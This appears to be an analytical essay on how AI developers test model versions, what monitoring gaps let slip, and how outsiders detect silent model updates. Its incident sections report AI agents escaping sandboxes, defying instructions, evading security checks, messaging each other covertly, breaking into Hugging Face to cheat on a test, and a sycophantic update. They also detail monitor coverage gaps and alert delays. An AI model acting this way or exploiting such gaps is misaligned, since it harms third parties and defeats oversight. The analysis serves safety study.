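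When a developer hopes to rule out a capability, using the highest score among the tested versions is cautious. If no version comes near a dangerous level, it matters little which one the developer releases. The highest of several scores also exaggerates the true ability, but here that makes the estimate more cautious.

The maximum is much less useful for measuring what retraining changed. This invented example shows three versions of a model on two tests:

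| Version | Virology test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 48% | 55% |
| Helpful-only version | 62% | 50% |
| Release candidate | 51% | 58% |
| Reported maximum | 62% | 58% |

No single version scored both 62% and 58%. Suppose the developer then updates the model, and the new release candidate scores 61% on virology while the highest score across the new versions is again 62%. The published figure stays at 62%, although the version available to users scores ten points higher than before.

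The number of versions tested also affects the maximum score. If all versions are equally capable and their errors are independent, the highest of three scores exceeds the true pass rate by an average of 0.85 standard errors, and the highest of six by 1.27. On a test of 400 tasks with a pass rate of 50%, a developer that went from testing three versions to six would report a gain of about one percentage point from the extra attempts alone. Publishing each version's score alongside the maximum would solve both problems and take almost no extra work.

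Reporting the highest rate across checkpoints requires more care for propensities. If a model misbehaves in 4%, 2% and 1% of cases at three successive checkpoints, reporting 4% is cautious. If the rates are instead 1%, 2% and 4%, and the developer tests only the first two checkpoints before releasing the third, the reported maximum is half the released model's rate, because a maximum is an upper limit only for the versions tested. A helpful-only version cannot replace the release candidate in these tests either, since training without refusals changes the behaviour that many of them measure.

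Developers can use the highest score across settings as well as across checkpoints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity because of its results at "xhigh" reasoning effort, although users get it at low effort. Even at the higher setting, it did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the larger reasoning model from the same generation. Using the higher-effort score protects against underestimating the model if someone finds a way to make it reason for longer, but that score doesn't measure what an ordinary user can do with it.

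### Which older model a new one is compared with

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI reports older models' scores using the latest versions of those models, so the values may differ slightly from those at launch. Someone deciding whether to switch models on release day needs this comparison, but tracking safety over time also requires the launch versions' scores. For example, if a model handled 95% of requests safely at launch, an update lowered that to 92%, and its successor handled 91% safely, a comparison with only the updated model would show a one-point drop, even though the rate had fallen four points since the earlier launch.

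A model's predecessor isn't always the one its version number suggests. The GPT-5.5 Instant card uses GPT-5.3 Instant as its main baseline because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its baseline for a similar reason. Each comparison may therefore cover more retraining than one step in version number suggests.

Rerunning old models is most valuable when the test itself has changed. For the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI used a new implementation of HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, and recomputed the scores of earlier models. It also began to correct for length, since longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. On the main test, the adjustment is

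adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000)/500

where length is the average number of characters in an answer. GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw score of 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant had 47.9, which looks like a loss of almost three points. But the later model's answers were nearly 500 characters shorter. After the adjustment, both models score 49.6. If OpenAI had applied the new method only to GPT-5.5 Instant, nobody could have told a better model from a different way of scoring.

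Because OpenAI has both models' answers to the same prompts, it can also use a paired test. It compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on deliberately difficult requests for disallowed content and found two statistically significant declines. The share of acceptable answers fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for sexual content. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters used in ChatGPT, so the scores measure the model alone and not what reaches users. It says that an additional safeguard is intended to stop graphic erotic material from reaching them.

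OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to its predecessor in the remaining categories, meaning that the differences weren't statistically significant. That is weak reassurance for extremism, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored 100% and GPT-5.5 Instant 94.3%. The card omits the number of prompts, but it can be worked out if OpenAI scored each prompt once and used the conventional 5% threshold. Because the older model made no errors, six failures by the newer one would have made the difference significant on the exact test, so there must have been fewer. The only number of prompts that fits all the published extremism scores is then 53, with three failures by GPT-5.5 Instant. A model with that failure rate would fail six or more of 53 prompts only about 8% of the time, so the test could easily miss a rise in failures from zero to nearly 6%.

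The older columns in the same row of OpenAI's table show a longer decline. On requests for sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers fell from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and finally 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last drop, of 3.5 points, for significance, and it wasn't statistically significant. Over all four models, however, the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. A rolling baseline can hide a gradual decline like this one. The prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so users wouldn't see failure rates this high, but that doesn't explain why the newer models did worse on them.

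The score for avoiding emotional reliance on the model also fell, from 99.5% to 96.3%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in such undesirable responses in online experiments before launch, and said it would investigate why this differed from the test result. Online experiments involve real conversations, but they reveal only what the developer's graders recognise as undesirable.

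The four cards that give enough detail for a comparison differ as follows:

| Model and date | Version tested | What changed before release | Older models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Near-final checkpoint for preparedness tests and external red-teaming; released checkpoint for the main safety tests | Better at following formats and instructions | Shown for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini |
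| o3-mini, January 2025 | Near-final checkpoint for red-teaming and two persuasion tests; launched checkpoint for the rest | Small post-training improvements | Shown for earlier OpenAI models |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Near-final checkpoint for every test | Not described | None in the results tables |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | The model without its filters, with extra reasoning effort for cybersecurity | Filters added and reasoning effort set to low | Taken from the models' latest versions; health scores recomputed |

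The missing columns for Grok 4 Fast matter because xAI concludes that the model's dangerous capabilities remain below those of Grok 4. To check this, a reader would have to find Grok 4's scores elsewhere and assume that xAI used the same prompts and harness for both models.

### Cards for updates

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was publishing separate safety results for some updates to existing models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) covers an update to two models already in use. It has sections on refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads), health advice and hallucinations. It also includes alignment tests, which check, among other things, whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users.

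For other updates, OpenAI adds an addendum to an existing card. This makes it easier to publish results quickly, but readers must work out which of the original results still apply. OpenAI's safety site lists GPT-6.1 Terra, a model with its own name and number, as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The most useful addition to such a document is a list of the tests the developer repeated and the ones it carried over, like the one OpenAI gave for o3-mini.

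OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It includes a change log and a section on internal deployment, which at least give OpenAI a place to record later corrections and use by staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI on its response to regressions in jailbreak tests, which was to adjust the boundaries of what the models refuse. That is reasonable, but if OpenAI made the adjustment through training, it also created a new version. A jailbreak score from before the adjustment would then describe a model that users never received, and OpenAI would also need to repeat its tests of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

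### When an earlier result still applies

OpenAI argues that test results from an earlier version still apply to the released one because late changes are small and keep the same base model. This is fairly convincing for knowledge, since a little extra training on following formats is unlikely to teach a model virology. It is less convincing for agent tasks, where a model may have the knowledge but fail because it misuses a tool.

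Sharing a base model is very weak evidence that two versions have the same propensities. OLMo 3's rate of unsafe answers doubled on one test during later post-training of the same base model. Even a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues badly weakened Llama's refusals with a few updates on harmful examples. They chose those examples to do damage, unlike a developer in a final round of training, but the developer still can't infer from the size of the round that the model's behaviour stayed the same.

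A developer can check at modest cost whether test results from a near-final checkpoint still apply to the final one. It could run its automated tests on both checkpoints, compare the scores task by task, and repeat the expensive tests if the scores differed by more than a limit set in advance. It could also save every attack that worked for the red-teamers and replay it on the final checkpoint. That would show whether old weaknesses remain, but not whether the last round of training introduced new ones that need a different attack.

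Developers also rely on monitoring after release, which covers the version people use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes adding misalignment monitoring to all tool use in the model's external deployment, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring can catch some problems that a near-final test missed, but only after users have the model. If OpenAI validated the monitor on an earlier checkpoint, that validation, like the tests, did not cover the released version.

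## Incidents in periods without adequate testing or monitoring

Developers have disclosed several incidents that involved monitoring gaps. In some, retraining caused the gap by changing the model's behaviour in a way that no existing test measured. In others, the developer did not monitor the kind of work involved for any version of the model. Retesting after each update would not have helped in those cases, although retraining still made the consequences worse.

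### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

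OpenAI had tested this version before releasing it. The offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease, and later said that this was the wrong call.

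The A/B test was a poor check because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often enjoy a flattering answer when they read it, so a model trained partly on their ratings can do well in a trial that also depends on their immediate reactions. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

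By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by editing the system prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users were exposed to the problem for roughly four days, and it ended that quickly because OpenAI still had the old weights and could serve them.

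Retraining caused this gap by changing a trait that no test in the release process measured, so running the same tests again would have produced the same pass. Each update could cause the same problem, and updates were frequent. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, which works out at about one every ten weeks. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. The second change is more useful for future updates, because the next unwanted trait may also be one that nobody has written a test for.

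### Claude Mythos Preview before internal use

Staff are usually the first to use a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to internal use. Testers can run many automated tests in parallel in a day, but the short period limits how rare a failure they can find. If they run 1,000 agent sessions and see no serious failure, the rule of three suggests that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If staff then run 20,000 sessions in a month, that bound still allows for up to 60 serious failures. Misbehaviour that appears only after several days of continuous work can't show up in a one-day review, however many sessions run in parallel.

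In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic states that the worst behaviour it saw came from earlier versions of the model. If later training removed that behaviour, the released version was safer than the ones staff had been using, and its test results understate the risk Anthropic took by using those earlier versions. The released version may also have had too little use for some of its rare failures to appear, since the latest version of a model has usually been used the least when its developer writes the system card.

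### The long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had trained the model to work on its own for very long periods. It passed the existing checks for internal deployment, and a limited number of staff began using it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the staff then saw failures the checks had missed, and the company paused access.

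In one case, the model got out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and published a result on a public site, although staff had told it to report only internally. In another, it knowingly evaded a security check that had blocked it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when blocked like this, while the new one kept trying.

A test built for short tasks can easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in every 10,000 steps. A 20-step test has a 0.2% chance of showing one, but a 2,000-step session has an 18% chance. Persistence makes the difference larger, because a model that meets an obstacle tries many times to get past it and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions in long sessions.

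Many of the safeguards checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. It also wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. OpenAI disclosed the episode on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access. It didn't give dates for the first internal use or the pause in access, so outsiders can't calculate how long staff used the model before anyone noticed the problem.

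Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is only modest evidence that the safeguards work, because the company didn't publish the number of tasks or the share of actions caught, and it had designed the safeguards around these same failures. At least one of the severity ratings also looks too low. The model had issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, which caused no harm only because it timed out.

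Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to pull a model that staff liked using, but objected to fixing failures one at a time as they appear. He compared a developer that keeps doing this to someone sitting on a time bomb, because the visible problems go away while the underlying one may remain. OpenAI's best reply is its observation that models that improved on tests derived from real incidents also behaved more safely in production. This suggests the fixes helped beyond the individual cases, but it is hard to know how far without figures.

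As with GPT-4o, the gap came from training, which produced a model that could work for much longer than the suite was built to test. Monitoring internal use did not prevent the first failures, but it allowed staff to find the problem before OpenAI gave the model to anyone else.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the most serious of the four cases, in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

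OpenAI's summary and the accompanying technical report give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples in late May |
| 26–27 June | During a cybersecurity evaluation, took control of an internal service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
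| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, removed the agents' access and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

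OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after the agents regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Agents had first got online without permission 54 days before OpenAI detected the activity. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

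OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the incident began. OpenAI said in its first disclosure that it ran the evaluation without the classifiers that stop dangerous cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It also said it had intentionally left off the safeguards developed for long-horizon deployment. Those safeguards had probably been in use for the withdrawn model since before 8 July, so OpenAI already had a monitor that could follow a whole session but did not use it here.

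A capability test is a reason to turn off anything that blocks or refuses an action, since blocking would lower the score. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person, because it would leave the score almost unchanged unless the model noticed it and behaved differently. OpenAI's technical report claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

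But more monitoring alone would not have been enough. Staff had seen the behaviour in late May, and on 27 June responders traced an alert to agents that were using an internal service to send messages and move through the network. They let the run continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it didn't understand how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this history, and OpenAI has accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

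The missing monitors were a gap in coverage that would have existed even if OpenAI had never changed the weights, and retesting each checkpoint would not have closed it. Retraining made the gap much more serious. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that, as the run went on, agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts and to send one another unauthorised messages. Training had reinforced the probing. The model had also been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned to look for both. OpenAI had no monitor on its reinforcement-learning runs at the time and measured these trends only after the break-in.

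Going back to older weights would not have undone everything either, because what one version leaves in a shared system can change what the next version can do. Axios reports that in a separate test, another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found sensitive material left behind by earlier agents and used it to gain new access.

### Monitoring coverage before and after the incident

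Two outside researchers happened to start examining OpenAI's internal monitoring on the day the company disclosed the incident. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by METR, summarizes their three weeks inside the company. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and one of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work it covered. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimates, and the Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes the coverage OpenAI claimed three months later.

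| Kind of work | Up to 21 July 2026 | By 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning runs | Not covered | Every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
| Internal evaluations | Monitors off where the incident began | Every evaluation of those models |
| Internal use of the coding tool Codex | 99.2% eligible for monitoring | All of it |
| All agent work by the strongest models | 75–94% eligible for monitoring | Most work by models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |

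From May to July, the monitor missed about 10% of eligible Codex activity because it skipped the moments when an agent condensed its earlier work to free up memory. It therefore reviewed about 89% of all Codex activity (0.992 × 0.9), not 99%. OpenAI staff found this fault before the outside review and fixed it during the review. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so the longer an agent worked without stopping, the longer its activity went unchecked. This problem grows as each generation of models can work for longer than the last.

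In August, OpenAI slowed its development of new models to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded system. Probes of the model's internal activity first screen its work. A second model then reviews suspicious cases, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs before a person is alerted.

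Because OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they pass. If the probes miss a failure confined to one stretch of activity, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the failure runs through 20 stretches and OpenAI samples each independently, the chance of including at least one rises to 64%. The most sensitive work doesn't depend on this sampling. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier training runs and internal Codex activity skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its work. OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent could delay a review by continuing to act.

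OpenAI deliberately keeps the monitors from influencing training. If one flags an attempt, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data, because it has seen models learn to hide misconduct when training punished them for revealing it. As a result, misbehaviour that earned a high reward still shapes the next checkpoint. Unless someone reads the flags and fixes the task or stops the run, the problem will keep getting worse while the monitor records it.

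Monitoring is less extensive outside the company. OpenAI monitors tool use by models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, but does not cover one of the two main interfaces through which developers send requests, and flagged cases do not routinely reach its own reviewers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company monitored all internal deployments that use tools, and most internal and external settings overall. These are the company's own statements, and Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes made after 21 July.

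### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI ran the new system on the agents' recorded behaviour to estimate what it would have achieved in July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

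The replay is also an easier test than a new incident would be. While investigating the original incident, OpenAI had used what it knew about the agents' actions to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. The agents in a recording can't react to being watched. The replay leaves out the human response, which is what failed after the alert of 27 June.

That response still depends on when the alert arrives. Because false alarms are so common, OpenAI alerts staff at any hour only for frontier training runs. For most other work, alerts reach people during office hours, and for internal Codex use they are switched off. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, twice the lead time in the replay. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses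 a critical alert within 30 minutes.

In September 2026, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. This was a large improvement on July, when the runs in which such behaviour developed had no monitor at all. The monitors also caught the escape without anyone knowing in advance what they would have to find. However, the incident happened in the only kind of work for which OpenAI can wake its staff, so it gives little evidence of how fast the company would respond to the same escape in an evaluation.

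Catching one escape doesn't establish the monitors' detection rate, since monitors that catch only half of such escapes would still have a 50% chance of catching the first. OpenAI reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases than those built on two smaller models, but it published no detection rates. It also acknowledged that part of Sol's advantage came from instructions tuned for that model. Those instructions may need retuning when OpenAI replaces the model behind the monitor.

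The four cases also can't show how often monitoring gaps lead to harm. Calculating that rate would require the number of gaps in which nothing went wrong, which developers don't publish, and the number of failures that nobody noticed, which they don't know. Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, but that may reflect how much it has disclosed as well as how it works. Developers could supply some of the missing data by reporting how many checkpoints their staff used before testing and how many hours agents ran without a monitor, including for months in which they found no problems.

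## What outsiders can learn about changes to deployed models

Most people who rely on a safety result can't inspect the model's weights. They send requests to a model name, and the company that runs the model can change the weights, system prompt or filters behind that name without telling anyone. Outsiders have to look for signs of a change in the company's documents, the data returned with each answer, or the answers themselves.

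### ChatGPT in the spring of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers could put the same questions to both versions of each model because OpenAI offered them through its API, which lets other programs send requests to a model.

In one task, researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and return only the code. The share of answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the submission invalid. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share was 52% for March and 70% for June. The gain of nine problems could be partly luck. GPT-4 had become worse at delivering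 code in the form requested, but nothing here suggests that it had become worse at programming. A product that fed the answers straight into other software would have broken, while someone copying the code by hand might have noticed an improvement.

The first version of the study didn't check whether the code was correct, and many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability, because fine-tuning an existing model mostly affects whether it displays the capabilities it already has. They also found that a mathematics task, which asked whether numbers were prime, had included only primes. When they added 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version still guessed "prime" almost every time, and the June version almost always guessed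 "composite".

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. These numbers were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded any with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor, so the March version could often get the answer by trying small divisors. The June version mostly didn't test divisors. It did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to four. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

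The distinction between capability and behaviour is less reassuring for safety, because refusing a request is a behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak added, its rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%. Anyone who cited GPT-4's March jailbreak figure that summer would have overstated its weakness by a factor of two and a half.

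### What a model name refers to

In ordinary software, a security warning applies to an exact version, and engineers can confirm that they have that version from its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name of a hosted model does not work this way. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that answers a request sent to the name i in circumstances c, such as a date, a country or a type of account. The name is referentially stable over a set of circumstances C if

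r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is a single configuration of weights, prompts, filters, software and hardware. A name can be stable for a day and unstable over a year, so a safety claim needs a name that stays stable for as long, and for as many users, as people mean to rely on it. GPT-4o's name failed this condition in April 2025, when it covered both the sycophantic update and the versions before and after. In the case of xAI's Grok, regulators took action after reports in December 2025 that it could generate sexualised images of minors, and it remains unclear which version had produced them and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

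Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed label that any provider attaches to its answers, OpenAI's "system fingerprint", which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served a request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, four of them dated versions that users generally treat as fixed. They kept the prompt, settings and account the same throughout. The steadiest name, GPT-4o's May 2024 version, returned 37 different fingerprints, the most common of which accounted for 18.8% of its answers. The general name GPT-4.1 returned 223.

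This rules out the field as a stable reference, but it doesn't show that OpenAI retrained a dated model 36 times in two months. A new fingerprint could come from different weights, software, hardware or settings, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers. For the same reason, an unchanged fingerprint wouldn't prove that the weights were unchanged. The field does carry some information. GPT-4o's general name shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the name pointed to that version. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

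### What companies disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could learn about model changes from public documents. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using 29 questions about matters such as version names, change logs and safety reports. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 points and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently.

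The totals add up very different things. Cohere came second with 22 points, although its terms of use forbid benchmarking and its safety report doesn't identify a fixed version. The individual answers are more useful:

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
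| A list of the version each general name now points to | 2 |
| A safety report that identifies the fixed version tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one tested | 0 |

The one company is Anthropic, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several checkpoints. OpenAI's GPT-5 card is more typical. It contains detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API users request versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI didn't specify which dated version the scores came from. Chatbot users are told even less, since none of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running.

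The model behind a general name can change a lot. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Companies can also serve a model differently under the same name. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Only one of seven hosting companies disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

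The scorecard measures what companies publish, so a low score doesn't show that a company tests carelessly or updates its models in secret. Outsiders who run their own tests may be breaking a contract, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on using the service to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, and rules on which changes companies must disclose.

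### Detecting a change from the answers

An outsider can look for changes to a deployed model without the company's help. The usual method is to send a few fixed prompts many times to collect a reference distribution of answers. Later, the outsider sends the same prompts again and uses a two-sample test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in what users ask as one source of drift, which using fixed prompts removes.

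Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the prompt to the single letter "x" and the answer to one token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over repeated requests and calculate

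S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and m is the number of tokens. To find out whether S is larger than chance would produce, they pool the samples, split them at random into two groups and recalculate S, many times over. If only 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

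*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its answers alone. The method avoids log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints (model services at particular providers) that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned them. Instead, it searches for border inputs, which are prompts whose two likeliest first tokens are practically tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but for a border input, tiny numerical differences between requests decide which of the two tokens appears. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

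Both groups tested their methods on slightly altered copies of small open models. The table gives the AUROC (here, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one) and the yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| What the outsider compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
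| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| First tokens at five border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 experiments, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the border-input method had an AUROC of 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. Its low cost matters because an earlier project spent $5 a day running ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days.

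Testing more often can catch changes sooner, but it also produces more false alarms. Statisticians judge a detector by the average time between false alarms and the average delay before it detects a real change, both of which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) defines for a related task. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every hour on an unchanged model, gives a false alarm about every four days. Suppose an outsider uses five border inputs, prompts on which two answers are nearly tied, and samples each three times, raising an alarm if every prompt gives the same answer all three times. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model does this on a single prompt with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, and on all five about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks then produce eight or nine false alarms a year. Daily checks produce about one every three years, but a change can go unnoticed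 for a day.

A better test can reduce false alarms and still catch most real drift. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to detect drift in a grader's standards. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Another test, which like Li and colleagues' bound on unseen failures stays valid however often someone checks the results, raised false alarms on only about 3% and caught at least 83% of each kind of real drift.

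Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared each day's log probabilities with the next day's. They used a very strict rule, reporting a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with openly published weights. None of the companies they asked confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice that the host had redirected a Mistral model's name to a larger model. They counted only shifts with at least four days of consistent results on either side, so they could have missed an update withdrawn as quickly as the sycophantic GPT-4o.

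The log-probability study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, compared with about six expected at the average rate for all providers. One of those endpoints was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which returned 129 different fingerprints in Ristea and Mavroudis's study a few months later. The two studies covered periods that don't overlap, and the strict rule could have missed small changes, but the contrast suggests that most new fingerprints reflect changes in how OpenAI runs the model rather than new weights.

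Changes that affect only some requests are harder to find. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests a case in which a service sends 10% of requests to the previous release of the same model, as a developer might during a gradual rollout. The method detected this 33% to 69% of the time with 200 requests, depending on the setting, and 62% to 93% of the time with 400. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

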